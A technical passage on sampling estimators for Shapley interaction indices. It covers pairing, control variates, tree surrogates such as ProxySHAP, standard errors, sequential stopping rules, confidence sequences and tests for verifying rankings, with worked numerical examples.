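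Pairing does not help in every game. *Improving KernelSHAP* proves that it reduces the variance of the unbiased version for the same number of coalition evaluations if the game satisfies a condition on the covariance between the values of coalitions and their complements. A weaker form of the condition holds for all games, but it does not imply the appendix's conclusion that the variance of every Shapley estimate falls. For example, if one player adds 1 to the output, another subtracts 1 and the others have no effect, a coalition and its complement always have opposite values. Evaluating the complement therefore yields no new information, and pairing doubles the variance of the unbiased version. The original KernelSHAP is exact in this game with or without pairing.

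All of these theorems concern single inputs. A pair interaction depends only on the even part. Replacing every coalition by its complement turns the pair's second difference in a context S into its second difference in the opposite context, which contains every player outside S except the pair. The sign and the weight stay the same, so the odd part contributes nothing. In general, an interaction depends on the part whose parity matches its order.

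The effect of pairing on pair interactions therefore depends on the estimator. SHAP-IQ gives a coalition and its complement the same multiplier for a pair. If the model returns nearly the same value for both, the second evaluation almost repeats the first, and pairing can double the sampling variance. Pairing does not cancel the overall level of the output, which was the main source of noise in SHAP-IQ, because that level belongs to the even part.

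In KernelSHAP-IQ, pairing has a real advantage. A coalition and its complement split the same pairs, so the third step of the algorithm effectively fits the average of their residuals. That average is

[v(T) + v(N \ T) − v(N) − v(∅)] / 2

The Shapley estimates from the first step have dropped out, because they always add up to v(N) − v(∅). Their errors can no longer affect the pair interactions. The joint effects of exactly three players also become harmless. Let x, y and z be 1 for players who are present and 0 for those who are absent. Game A's value is xyz, and adding the value of the complement gives

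xyz + (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z) = 1 − x − y − z + xy + xz + yz

The right-hand side contains no product of three variables, so a function whose terms each involve at most two variables fits it exactly. Once the sample determines all the coefficients, paired KernelSHAP-IQ therefore returns 0.5 for the pair (i, j) in Game A and 0.1 in Game B, with no sampling variance.

Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement has two disadvantages. The complement adds no new equation for the pair interactions, so the minimum number of evaluations for 20 players rises from about 200 to about 380. The joint effects of four players also do not cancel, and a run has only half as many independent draws to average them out. Well above the minimum, pairing reduces the variance of pair interactions if the misfit comes mainly from joint effects of an odd number of players, such as three. It increases the variance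 if effects of four or a larger even number of players dominate. Comparing ten paired and ten unpaired runs on a typical input, with the same number of evaluations in each run, would show which case applies to a given model.

### Control variates

A control variate is a second quantity with a known exact value, which one estimates from the same samples. Let g be a simple approximation of the model whose Shapley values follow from a formula. If the sample overestimates the Shapley value of g, it probably overestimates that of v as well, and one can subtract part of the error:

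corrected estimate = estimate for v − c · (estimate for g − exact value for g)

The best choice of c multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) reported reductions in the variability of Shapley estimates of up to 90%. A 90% reduction in variance requires a correlation of about 0.95 and means that 90% fewer samples are needed for the same precision.

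The formula applies to any sampled average, including an interaction, but the reported savings are for single inputs. A control that works for Shapley values may be useless for pairs. If g contains only single and pair effects, its second difference is the same in every context, so a sampled average of it has no error to subtract. To reduce the variance of averaged second differences, g must include interactions among at least three players. Simpler controls can help with SHAP-IQ, because much of its noise comes from the level of the output and from single effects.

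### ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP

Decision trees can represent the joint effects of many players without a separate coefficient for each group. ProxySPEX (Butler et al., 2025) and ProxySHAP (Thies et al.) both use tree ensembles as surrogates. They encode each sampled coalition as a row of zeros and ones and train the ensemble to predict its value.

ProxySPEX then rewrites the ensemble as a sum of Fourier terms. Each term belongs to a set of players and changes sign whenever one of them joins or leaves. Because the number of terms can grow as 4^d with the depth d of the trees, the method keeps only the smallest set that accounts for 95% of the total squared size. It optionally refits these terms to the sampled values, then converts them into interactions.

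ProxySHAP skips this conversion. A leaf of a tree contributes its value c if all players in a set R are present and all players in a set L are absent. If every member of the pair is in R or L, the leaf adds the following amount to the pair's Shapley interaction:

c · (−1)^u / [(a + b + 1) · C(a + b, a)]

Here u is the number of the pair's members in L, a is the number of other players in R, and b is the number of other players in L. In Game A, a tree can reproduce the model exactly with one non-zero leaf, where c = 1, R contains i, j and k, and L is empty. For the pair (i, j), a is 1 and both b and u are 0, so the formula gives ½, the correct interaction. In tests by Thies and colleagues, this calculation was from 2 to more than 10,000 times as fast as the Fourier method, except for some triples in very shallow trees.

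The surrogate's accuracy depends on its settings. Shallow trees worked best with few coalitions and deeper trees with many. The default was 100 trees with a depth of up to 6, but for games with more than 1,000 players, 2,000 trees of depth 3 gave clearly lower errors at every budget tested.

### When to correct the surrogate

ProxySHAP can correct its surrogate's bias, using the fact that the interactions of two games add up when the games do:

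I(v) = I(surrogate) + I(v − surrogate)

It calculates the first term from the trees and estimates the second with SHAP-IQ's formula, using the residuals at the sampled coalitions. This is a control variate with c = 1 and a surrogate that adapts to the model. The correction's sampling variance grows with the number of players and the interaction order.

With 20 players, the worst-case variance factor for pairs is 57.7. If no residual exceeds 0.05 and the residuals behave like those of a fixed surrogate, the standard error of the correction is at most 0.012 with 1,000 coalitions and 0.004 with 10,000. The correction reduces mean squared error only if the surrogate's bias exceeds the correction's standard error.

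Thies and colleagues recommend the correction when the game has fewer than 30 players, or when the budget far exceeds n^(k − 1) for interactions up to order k. The second condition is easy to misread. For pairs among 60 players, n^(k − 1) is only 60, but in their experiments the correction paid off in medium-sized games only with budgets above 10,000. The observed limits are more useful:

- For pairs under the Shapley interaction index, the correction still helped with up to 90 players, given a large budget.
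- For pairs under the Banzhaf index, it stopped helping at roughly 35 players with 35,000 coalitions.
- For triples, it made the estimates worse in games with more than 30 players, even with large budgets.

The correction can also fail because ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions to train the trees and to calculate the residuals. If the trees reproduce every sampled value, all residuals are zero and so is the correction, although the surrogate may be wrong for coalitions it has not seen. Splitting the sample into separate training and correction sets would avoid this, but it increased the error in the tests because each set had fewer coalitions.

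### The 54-dataset benchmark

Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 54 datasets (46 tabular, five of images, two of molecules and one of film reviews), explaining 30 inputs from each. They measured error as the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared exact interactions, so a value of 0.01 means that a typical error is 10% of a typical interaction.

ProxySHAP had the lowest error in most cases, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ had the lowest error for pairs on some datasets with 33 to 36 players when the budget was large. A ProxySHAP variant that replaces the trees with a regression on interaction terms was sometimes better than the trees, but became too slow with many players or at higher orders.

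The results for large inputs need some caution because, for tables with more than 25 columns, the explained model was itself an ensemble of decision trees, which gives a tree surrogate an advantage. This applies to 24 of the 25 datasets with more than 25 players; the exception is a molecule dataset with 35. Thies and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to their results for other model types, but among those, exact interactions for more than 35 players were available only in synthetic games. The error bars show the variation between the 30 explained inputs, not how much the estimate for one input changes when the run is repeated.

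The largest practical test used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Thies and colleagues explained 200 image-text pairs with about 60 to 72 players each, using 1,000 to 100,000 model calls per explanation. 1,000 calls are fewer than a regression on all pairs of players needs, since even 60 players have 1,770 pairs. Uncorrected ProxySHAP gave better explanations than the regression and ProxySPEX for the same computing time. The correction made the calculation take about ten times as long and did not improve the result. Thies and colleagues also show an explanation for another vision-language model, SigLIP-2, from 2,048 calls.

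These tests had no exact interactions for CLIP. They measured whether the model's score changes quickly when one adds or removes the explanation's top-ranked players. A good result on this measure does not show that individual interaction values are precise.

Reported budgets for models like CLIP can count either model calls or coalition values. CLIP processes images and texts separately, so one can combine every sampled image coalition with every sampled text coalition. With 1,000 calls, this produced about 26,000 coalition values in one version of CLIP and about 279,000 in another. Many of these values share an image or text coalition, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent draws.

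### Stable estimates with a large bias

The bias of a stable surrogate can be many times its standard error. For example, suppose a game with 20 players has value 1 when four specific players are all present and 0 otherwise. The exact Shapley interaction of any two of the four is 1/3. If a regression on single players and pairs is fitted to coalitions that include each player with probability ½, its pair coefficients are biased estimates of these Shapley interactions.

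As the number of samples grows, the coefficient approaches 0.25, the Banzhaf interaction, because the regression weights all coalitions equally and has no terms for three or four players. With 10,000 evaluations, the standard error is about 0.006 and the instability ratio about 0.03. The estimate is very stable by the usual threshold of 0.1, but it is 25% too low. This bias is about 15 times the standard error, so a confidence interval from repeated runs would almost never contain the exact value.

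Tree surrogates can fail in the same way. Trees of depth 2 have at most two players on any path, so they assign exactly 0 to every triple in every run. In ProxySPEX, dropping the smaller Fourier terms can consistently remove weak interactions.

### Standard errors without a formula

KernelSHAP, KernelSHAP-IQ and tree surrogates have no simple variance formula, so the most reliable way to estimate their variance is the repeat-run procedure described earlier. Every run needs the full sampling budget, because a surrogate's bias and variance can both change with the number of coalitions.

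For KernelSHAP, *Improving KernelSHAP* describes a cheaper method, which the paper also uses to decide when to stop. It divides one long run of B samples into batches of m samples, calculates a separate estimate from each batch and scales the variance between batches:

variance of the full run ≈ (m / B) · variance between batches

The formula assumes that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. There is no proof of this for the original KernelSHAP, but the product of variance and sample size was roughly constant on three data sets.

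For interactions, each batch must contain well over the minimum number of samples the regression needs. With 20 players and 211 coefficients, splitting a 2,500-sample run into batches of 250 would overstate its standard error by a factor of about 2.5, while splitting a 10,000-sample run into batches of 1,000 would overstate it by only about 11%. With ten batches, the standard error is still uncertain by 24%, as it is with any ten runs. Batching is unsuitable for tree surrogates because their variance may not follow the square-root law.

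The bootstrap needs no additional model evaluations:

1. Store every sampled coalition with its value.
2. Draw B coalitions from this list at random with replacement, so that some occur several times and others not at all.
3. Repeat the entire fit on the new list, including any correction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 200 times and calculate the standard deviation of each interaction.

Bootstrap resampling should follow the original sampling design. If the run used complementary pairs, the bootstrap should draw whole pairs. Every bootstrap sample should include the coalitions that the estimator always evaluates, such as the empty and full ones. For CLIP runs that combine image and text coalitions, the bootstrap should draw the two kinds separately, because treating all combinations as independent would make the standard error far too small.

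On average, a bootstrap sample contains 63% of the distinct coalitions in the original list. A regression with 211 coefficients therefore needs at least 334 evaluations for a typical bootstrap sample to determine them, and considerably more for a reliable standard error. The bootstrap can overstate the variance if the original run drew coalitions without replacement and covered a large share of them. It understates the variance if the sample missed rare but influential coalitions, as in the pilot runs described earlier.

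For a large set of explanations, a reasonable compromise is to make ten full reruns on a few typical inputs and compare the spread of the results with the bootstrap's estimate of it. If the two agree, the bootstrap can supply standard errors for the remaining inputs. Neither reruns nor the bootstrap can detect a surrogate's bias.

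## Stopping a run once its estimates are precise enough

Fixing the number of samples in advance requires a value for the variance, and a pilot run can supply a poor one. The alternative is to sample in batches, check the error after each batch and stop when it is small enough:

1. Choose a tolerance, a batch size, a minimum budget and a maximum budget.
2. Evaluate a batch of coalitions and combine it with all earlier ones.
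3. Recalculate the estimates and their standard errors.
4. Stop if the standard errors meet the tolerance and the run has passed its minimum budget. Otherwise, forecast the remaining cost and return to step 2, unless the maximum budget is exhausted.

### The convergence rule for KernelSHAP

In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee compare the largest standard error of any player with the gap between the largest and smallest estimated Shapley values. The run stops when

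largest standard error < t · (largest Shapley value − smallest Shapley value)

Their example threshold is t = 0.01. If the estimates range from −0.1 to 0.3, every standard error must be below 0.004, so each 95% interval is at most about ±0.008.

The forecast relies on the square-root law. Let N be the samples used so far and q the current ratio of the largest standard error to the gap. The forecast for the total is

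N · (q/t)²

For example, a ratio of 0.03 after 2,000 samples gives a forecast of 18,000 samples for t = 0.01.

Covert and Lee compared such forecasts with the number of samples that runs actually needed. They used Shapley values for a census income prediction with t = 0.005, and two measures of an input's importance over a whole data set, Shapley Effects and SAGE, with t = 0.02. (The paper's text mentions 250 runs, but the figure caption mentions 100.) The forecasts were too high on average, but as sampling continued, this bias shrank and the forecasts fell within a narrower range around the true number.

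One likely reason for the excess is that the rule uses the largest of several noisy standard errors. The effect would be stronger for interactions, because there are more of them. If all 91 pairs of a 14-word review have the same true standard error and independent errors, the largest value measured from ten batches is typically about 1.6 times the true value, which makes the forecast about 2.5 times what it should be.

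A run can also stop too early. The published pseudocode for the original KernelSHAP checks for convergence after every batch and sets no minimum number of batches. A standard error calculated from two batches has a relative uncertainty of 76%, so it can easily fall below the threshold by chance.

*shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, applies the rule to several explained inputs at once by using the median over them, so up to half of the inputs may still be above the threshold when the run stops.

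### Perturbations to go

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a weighted linear function to the model's outputs for perturbed copies of the input. The Bayesian versions treat the misfit of the linear function as random noise and give each coefficient a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.

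The user specifies an interval size W and a confidence level. After a small number S of initial perturbations, the number still needed is

G = 4s² / [π̄ · (W/z)²] − S

where s² is the weighted squared misfit, π̄ is the average weight of the perturbations, and z is 1.96 for 95%. The factor 4 arises because an input that is present half of the time has a variance of 1/4, and the variance of a regression coefficient is inversely proportional to the variance of its input. If s²/π̄ is 0.05 and W is 0.02, the total is 1,921 perturbations. With S = 200, 1,721 remain.

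The paper calls W the width of the interval, but in the formula W is 1.96 standard errors, or half the width. A full width of 0.02 would take 7,683 perturbations in total. The factor of 4 also assumes that each input is present or absent independently of the others. If a program draws coalitions in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights, the factor is about 7 for 20 players, assuming the misfit has the same variance for all coalitions.

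Slack and colleagues tested the forecast on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, with 200 initial perturbations and six target interval sizes. The required number of perturbations ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest target and from 200 to 20,000 for stricter ones, so no single sample size would have suited all images. When they ran the forecast number of perturbations, the intervals were close to the requested size on average.

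That result shows that the forecast predicts the size of the interval. They also checked whether intervals from 100 perturbations contained the right value, using estimates from 10,000 as the reference. BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained the reference value in 91.4% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the data. For BayesSHAP, the range was 87.9% to 98.4%, although the text gives 89.2% as the lower end. In the worst case, the intervals therefore missed the reference value more than twice as often as the intended 5%, even without repeated checking.

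The same paper proposes focused sampling, which more often picks perturbations where the fitted function's predictions are least certain. With BayesLIME on photographs of French bulldogs, explanations stabilized within a couple of hundred model queries, compared with over 1,000 for random sampling. The paper's tests showed no sign that focused sampling changed the explanation. In general, though, the best linear fit to a nonlinear model depends on how often each coalition is sampled, so estimating Shapley values or interactions from focused samples requires reweighting them.

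### The risk of checking repeatedly

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the exact value at one sample size chosen in advance. Checking it after every batch gives it several chances to miss. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the probability of a false positive when a trial repeatedly tests its accumulating data at the 5% level and the two treatments are equally effective. A false positive here means that the 95% interval excludes the true difference of zero, so the same probabilities apply to intervals around an interaction if the estimates are approximately normal and the batches are the same size.

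| Checks | Chance that at least one 95% interval misses | Level per check that restores 5% overall | Multiplier instead of 1.96 | Samples for the same interval size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.96 | 1 |
| 3 | 11% | 2.21% | 2.29 | 1.36 times |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% | 2.41 | 1.52 times |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% | 2.56 | 1.70 times |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% | 2.67 | 1.86 times |

With 100 checks, the chance of a miss is 37%, and a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gave 37.6%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the chance reaches 100% if sampling may continue indefinitely. Pocock's remedy is to decide on the number of checks before starting and use the stricter level at each one. The last two columns follow from his levels.

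These probabilities matter most when the run stops as soon as an interval excludes zero, because that rule selects moments when the estimate is extreme. Stopping when the standard error falls below a fixed tolerance is much less risky. For normally distributed data, the sample variance is independent of the sample mean, so a small standard error does not indicate an extreme estimate. The run can still stop too soon because it has underestimated the variance. A tolerance proportional to the estimate restores some of the selection effect, because overestimating the interaction makes the run stop sooner.

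Estimating more pairs creates more chances for error. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) simulated 40 related risk estimates. At least one ordinary 95% interval missed the true value in 18.9% of the simulations at a single check, and the share rose to 76.2% over 20 checks.

When a run already corrects for many pairs, also correcting for several checks requires relatively few extra samples. With 190 pairs, the union bound sets the multiplier at 3.65. Checking each pair three times produces 570 intervals and raises the multiplier to 3.92, which requires 15% more samples.

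### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the exact value. Because this guarantee covers every sample size, one can check the interval after each evaluation and stop for any reason. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a method for evaluating game-playing agents, stops at the first sample size where half the interval's width is no larger than the tolerance.

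Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, derive a version that uses both the known range of the data and the variance observed so far. For independent contexts, with r the range of the second differences and Y₁, Y₂, … their sampled values, the interval after m contexts extends on either side of the mean by

[ln(2/δ) + h · Σ (Yᵢ − previous mean)²] / (m · λ)

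h = [−ln(1 − rλ) − rλ] / r²

Here δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and the previous mean is the average of the values before Yᵢ. The user fixes λ between 0 and 1/r before sampling. This choice determines the sample size at which the interval is most efficient.

In Game B, where r is 1.8, λ = 0.15 gives an interval of ±0.05 after about 1,000 contexts. An ordinary interval computed only once needs 425, so being able to check at any time takes about 2.4 times as many contexts. If the only known range is 4, which follows from the output being a probability, λ = 0.105 gives the same precision after about 1,200 contexts. Hoeffding's formula for a fixed sample size then requires 11,805 because it does not use the observed variance.

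The confidence sequence also prevents a run from stopping just because it has missed rare contexts. If the first 100 second differences are all 0, the ordinary interval has zero width, but the confidence sequence with r = 4 and λ = 0.105 still extends 0.35 in both directions.

With a constant λ, the intervals eventually stop shrinking, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give a formula for reducing λ during the run. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) shows that suitable confidence sequences shrink in proportion to 1/√m, apart from logarithmic factors.

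Waudby-Smith and Ramdas demonstrate the method on a game in which seven people share a ride along one street. Taking them home separately would cost 1, 10, 40, 80, 130, 175 and 200, and a group pays the cost of its most distant member. In a typical run, the intervals identified the person with the highest Shapley value after 1,252 orderings, about a quarter of the 7! = 5,040 possible.

The most distant passenger has an exact Shapley value of 81.8 and the next one 56.8, so the intervals could separate while they were still wide. The run could therefore establish rank without producing precise estimates. Sampling would also be a poor way to explain a seven-player model, which has only 128 coalitions to enumerate.

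The example samples without replacement, so no ordering occurs twice, and the intervals are narrower once the sample covers a substantial share of the orderings. The method carries over directly to the pair index, which is an average over orderings of the n − 1 players other than i. Sampling without replacement hardly matters for larger inputs, though, because 14 players already give 13!, or about 6.2 billion, orderings.

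These guarantees require a known range and draws that are either independent or made without replacement. They suit averaged second differences. SHAP-IQ's reweighted values can be very large for some coalitions, and this wide range widens the intervals. Regressions and tree surrogates do not average independent terms. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops approximate confidence sequences that need no known range, but they rely on large samples, as ordinary central-limit intervals do. For a regression, a small number of planned checks with Pocock's multipliers is simpler.

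### Applying the rules to interactions

Covert and Lee tested their rule on Shapley values, and Slack and colleagues tested theirs on the coefficients of single inputs. Neither group tested interactions, for which the denominator in a relative rule is harder to choose. The table shows three rules applied to the pair (i, j) in Game B, with separately sampled contexts. The pair's interaction is 0.1, while the interactions of all pairs in the game range from −0.4 to 0.5.

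| Requirement | Largest standard error allowed | Contexts for (i, j) | If every interaction is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error below 1% of the pair's own interaction | 0.001 | about 277,000 | the run practically never stops |
| Standard error below 1% of the range over all pairs | 0.009 | about 3,400 | the run practically never stops |
| 95% interval of at most ±0.05 | 0.026 | about 425 | the run stops normally |

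Dividing the standard error by the range works when only a few pairs are weak, but not when the model is nearly additive and all interactions are weak. The measured range then consists of noise and shrinks together with the standard error. For 190 pairs with equal and independent errors, the ratio stays near 0.18 however many samples the run uses.

A safer rule is to combine the range with a fixed minimum tolerance, in units of the model's output, and stop when the standard error is below the larger of the two. The minimum should reflect both the smallest interaction that would matter to a reader and the resolution of the value function. For example, if v(S) is the success rate on ten tasks, it can only change in increments of 0.1. *SkillShapley* (2026), which estimates the value of individual steps in an AI agent's instructions, ignores changes smaller than the increments of its benchmark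 score.

A threshold of t = 0.01 can require many evaluations for pairs. In Game A with 20 players, the range is 0.5, so the largest standard error must be below 0.005. SHAP-IQ has a standard error of about 0.02 for two inactive players after 10,000 evaluations, so it would need roughly 160,000 to meet this threshold. With t = 0.05, the run could stop at 10,000. Each interaction order also needs its own check, because higher orders are usually noisier and a single threshold for single players, pairs and triples would keep the run going until the triples met it.

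Perturbations to go extends naturally to a regression with pair terms if every player is present with probability ½. The factor 4 in its formula becomes 16 for pairs and 64 for triples. For Game A, the misfit variance is 1/64, and the formula gives 384 evaluations for an interval of ±0.05. But with 20 players, the regression needs at least 211 evaluations, and 384 is too close to that minimum for the formula to hold. The interval after 384 evaluations is still about ±0.075, and reaching ±0.05 takes about 600.

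Whether every pair must meet the tolerance before the run stops depends on what the explanation will contain. Every pair needs adequate precision if the explanation will claim that no other pair interacts strongly. A list of the ten strongest pairs also requires this, since a pair outside the current list may belong in it. If the user chose a handful of pairs before sampling, the run can stop when the least precise of those meets the tolerance. A general overview can reasonably use a pooled standard error and mark the pairs that remain uncertain. Monitoring only the pairs that look strongest at each check is a mistake, because sampling errors partly determine which pairs those are.

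The minimum budget prevents a run from stopping on an unreliable standard error. For averaged second differences, it should be large enough to include rare contexts that might matter. A regression needs several times as many evaluations as coefficients, and SVARM-IQ needs samples in every stratum. If the standard error comes from batches, ten batches are a sensible minimum.

The maximum budget limits the number of evaluations when a tolerance is unattainable or a forecast was too low. It should not exceed 2^n, the number of evaluations full enumeration requires. A forecast above 2^n is a reason to switch to the exact calculation immediately. A run that reaches its maximum still produces usable estimates, but the report should give their actual standard errors and state that they missed the target.

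### A run of Game B in three batches

The following numbers are illustrative. The aim is to estimate the interaction of (i, j) to within ±0.05, using at most three batches of 200 contexts. Each batch takes 800 evaluations, and the multiplier for three checks is 2.29. The second column lists how many contexts in the new batch contain both k and l, only k, only l, and neither.

| Contexts so far | New batch | Estimate | Standard error | Interval | Forecast total for ±0.05 | Forecast total for a 10% standard error |
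|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64, 38, 29, 69 | 0.138 | 0.037 | ±0.085 | 583 | 1,460 |
| 400 | 70, 30, 36, 64 | 0.107 | 0.026 | ±0.060 | 580 | 2,420 |
| 600 | 67, 31, 36, 66 | 0.097 | 0.021 | ±0.049 | target met | 2,930 |

The first batch happens to contain more contexts with only k than with only l, so its estimate is too high. Its interval is also too wide to stop, and the forecast of 583 contexts means two more batches are needed. After the third batch, the run stops with an estimate of 0.097 ± 0.049 from 2,400 evaluations. The exact interaction is 0.1.

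The last column shows what the forecast would have been with a relative target, a standard error of at most 10% of the estimate. The measured variance hardly changes between the first and third checks, but the forecast doubles because the estimate in its denominator falls from 0.138 to 0.097. The correct total for that target is about 2,770 contexts.

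## Checking signs, rankings and the strongest interactions

Many explanations consist of claims that two words reinforce each other, that one pair interacts more strongly than another, or that a list contains the five strongest pairs, with no claim about the exact size of an interaction. These claims need very different numbers of samples, so it makes sense to choose the claim before the tolerance.

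### Sample sizes for a sign and for a gap

A run establishes the sign of an interaction if its 95% interval excludes zero, that is, if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a positive interaction θ, 80% of estimates are above θ minus 0.84 standard errors. The run therefore has an 80% chance of establishing the sign if θ is at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With a standard error of τ/√m, this gives

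m ≥ 7.85 · τ² / θ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. In Game B, τ² is 0.2767 and θ is 0.1, so the sign takes about 218 contexts. Estimating the value to within 10% takes about 10,630, as calculated earlier.

To show that one interaction is larger than another, a run has to estimate the difference between them, which I call the gap g. If the two estimates use separate samples, their variances add up:

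m ≥ 7.85 · (τ₁² + τ₂²) / g²

For a gap of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.5, this is 7.85 · 0.5/0.0025, or about 1,570 contexts for each pair.

| Claim | Contexts per pair |
|---|---|
| Sign of (i, j) in Game B, for one pair chosen in advance | 218 |
| The same sign, with a 95% guarantee covering all 190 pairs | 558 |
| Value of (i, j) in Game B to within 10% | 10,630 |
| Order of two interactions that differ by 0.05 | 1,570 |
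| Order of two interactions that differ by 0.01 | 39,200 |

The second row replaces 1.96 with 3.65, the multiplier that the union bound gives for 190 pairs. The last two rows differ by a factor of 25 because the gap is squared.

Estimates that share random coalitions can need fewer or more samples than the gap formula gives. If their errors have correlation ρ and equal standard deviations, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.8 reduces 1,570 contexts to 314, and a correlation of −0.5 raises them to 2,355. In *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) correlate the players' estimates to find the players with the highest Shapley values. This doesn't reduce the average squared error but can make the order more reliable. In their experiments, the methods that estimated all values most accurately were not always the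 best at finding the top players.

Subtracting the two interaction estimates within each run and taking the standard deviation of the differences across runs already accounts for their correlation, so there is no need to know it separately.

### Measures of agreement between runs

Three measures describe whether repeated runs support the same statements:

- Rank correlation compares the complete order of all M pairs in two runs. Spearman's version is 1 − 6 · Σ d² / [M(M² − 1)], where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones.
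- Top-k overlap is the number of pairs that appear in the top k of both runs, divided by k. The Jaccard index divides the same number by the count of pairs that appear in at least one of the two lists. If two runs share two of their top three pairs, the overlap is 0.67 and the Jaccard index is 0.5.
- Sign agreement is the share of runs in which an interaction has its more common sign.

One explanation can score higher than another on rank correlation but lower on top-k overlap. For example, two explanations might each cover 190 pairs, with every estimate having an independent normal error with a standard error of 0.05. In the first, three pairs have an interaction of 0.5 and the others have an interaction of zero, as in Game A. In the second, the interactions are evenly spaced, 0.01 apart, from −0.945 to 0.945.

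| Exact interactions | Rank correlation between two runs | Pairs shared by the two top threes |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.5, 187 at zero | 0.05 | 3 |
| Evenly spaced, 0.01 apart | 0.99 | about 1 |

In the first explanation, noise shuffles the 187 zero pairs, but none of them comes close to 0.5, so the top three are practically always the same pairs. Their order changes because they are tied. In the second explanation, a typical error moves a pair by about five places, which hardly matters in a ranking of 190 but is enough to replace most of the top three. A rank correlation, whether high or low, therefore does not show whether a list of the strongest pairs is reliable.

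Sign agreement should also be compared with what chance would produce. If an interaction's true value is zero, the signs from ten runs split about six to four on average, and all ten agree with probability 1/512. Among 190 such interactions with independent errors, there is a 31% chance that at least one has the same sign in all ten runs. Keeping that chance below 5% requires agreement across at least 13 runs.

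None of these measures needs exact values. When exact values are available, as in benchmarks, researchers compare the estimated top k with the true top k. Muschalik and colleagues report this as precision at five for interaction estimators, including some tests on triples. In *PolySHAP*, adding higher-order terms to the regression improved precision at five for Shapley values less clearly than it improved squared error. The fit minimizes squared error, not ranking errors.

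### S-LIME

The best-known demonstration of unstable rankings concerns individual features rather than interactions. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest, using 1,000 perturbations each time. The forest was trained on breast cancer data with 30 features. Every run selected five features, but only three features appeared consistently.

They also measured the average Jaccard index over 20 runs for sets of top features, from the top one to the top five. It was 1.0 for the top two but only 0.61 for the top one. The top two features were therefore the same in every run, but their order varied. A value of 0.61 corresponds to one feature ranking first in 15 runs and the other in 5.

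LIME, as used here, adds features one at a time, always choosing the one most correlated with what the explanation has not yet accounted for. Before accepting a choice, S-LIME tests whether the leading feature would probably beat the runner-up again in a new run:

observed gap > z · √(2 · s² / N)

Here s² is the variance of the difference between the two features' scores for a single perturbation, N is the number of perturbations, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The factor 2 appears because the old run and the new run both contain errors. If the test fails, S-LIME uses the p-value to calculate a larger sample size. For example, a p-value of 0.20 with 1,000 perturbations gives a new sample size of about 3,820.

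With up to 10,000 perturbations, the Jaccard index rose to 1.0 for the top one through top four features and to 0.85 for the top five, where two features had similar effects. The procedure needs this limit because it would never stop if two features were exactly tied.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time. This gives 600 candidate inputs, about as many as there are pairs in an explanation with 35 players. For two patients, LIME's Jaccard index was between 0.17 and 0.37, while S-LIME's was between 0.78 and 1.0 with up to 100,000 perturbations.

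### Verifying a ranking after the run

S-LIME compares only the two leading features at each step. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests for the whole top of a ranking, including one that works on estimates already calculated. This test assumes that the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with known standard errors.

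The test starts with the highest estimate and checks whether its lead would be surprising if some lower-ranked feature were really at least as important. The calculation takes into account that the feature was selected for having the highest estimate. If the lead is large enough, the test moves on to second place, and it stops at the first rank it cannot verify. With equal standard errors, each step reduces to comparing a feature with the next one down:

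(higher estimate − lower estimate) / standard error of the difference > 1.96

for 95% confidence. There is no need to divide the 5% among all possible comparisons. This makes the test more powerful than an earlier method that does, and on German credit data it tended to verify more ranks.

Suppose three features have estimates of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.03. The difference between the first two has a standard error of 0.042, so the lead is 2.4 standard errors and the test verifies that the first feature ranks first. If each estimate had a standard error of 0.04, the lead would be only 1.8 standard errors and the test would verify no ranks. A second version of the test, which ignores order, would still confirm that the first two features are the top two, since both estimates are far above 0.10.

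Goldwasser and Hooker tried both versions on neural networks for five tabular data sets with 12 to 30 features. They explained 30 inputs from each and repeated every explanation 50 times. For every input, the share of runs with a false claim stayed within the permitted rate, though a run that verified nothing counted as correct. With about 2,100 sampled coalitions on the German credit data, the test could not verify even first place at 95% confidence for more than a quarter of the inputs.

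### StableSHAP and SPRT-SHAP

Goldwasser and Hooker also built the test into two algorithms that continue sampling until they can verify the top K features. StableSHAP samples every feature separately, starting with 100 samples each and using at most 10,000. When it cannot separate two features, it discards the samples of both and draws new ones. The new number for each is

(1.96 / observed gap)² · (sum of the two variances)

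at 95% confidence, or a version that gives more samples to the feature with the larger variance. For a gap of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.5, this is about 770 samples per feature, half of the 1,570 calculated above. The formula contains no allowance for bad luck, so the next test succeeds only half of the time even if the observed gap is exactly right. The 10% buffer that Goldwasser and Hooker suggest raises this to about 54%.

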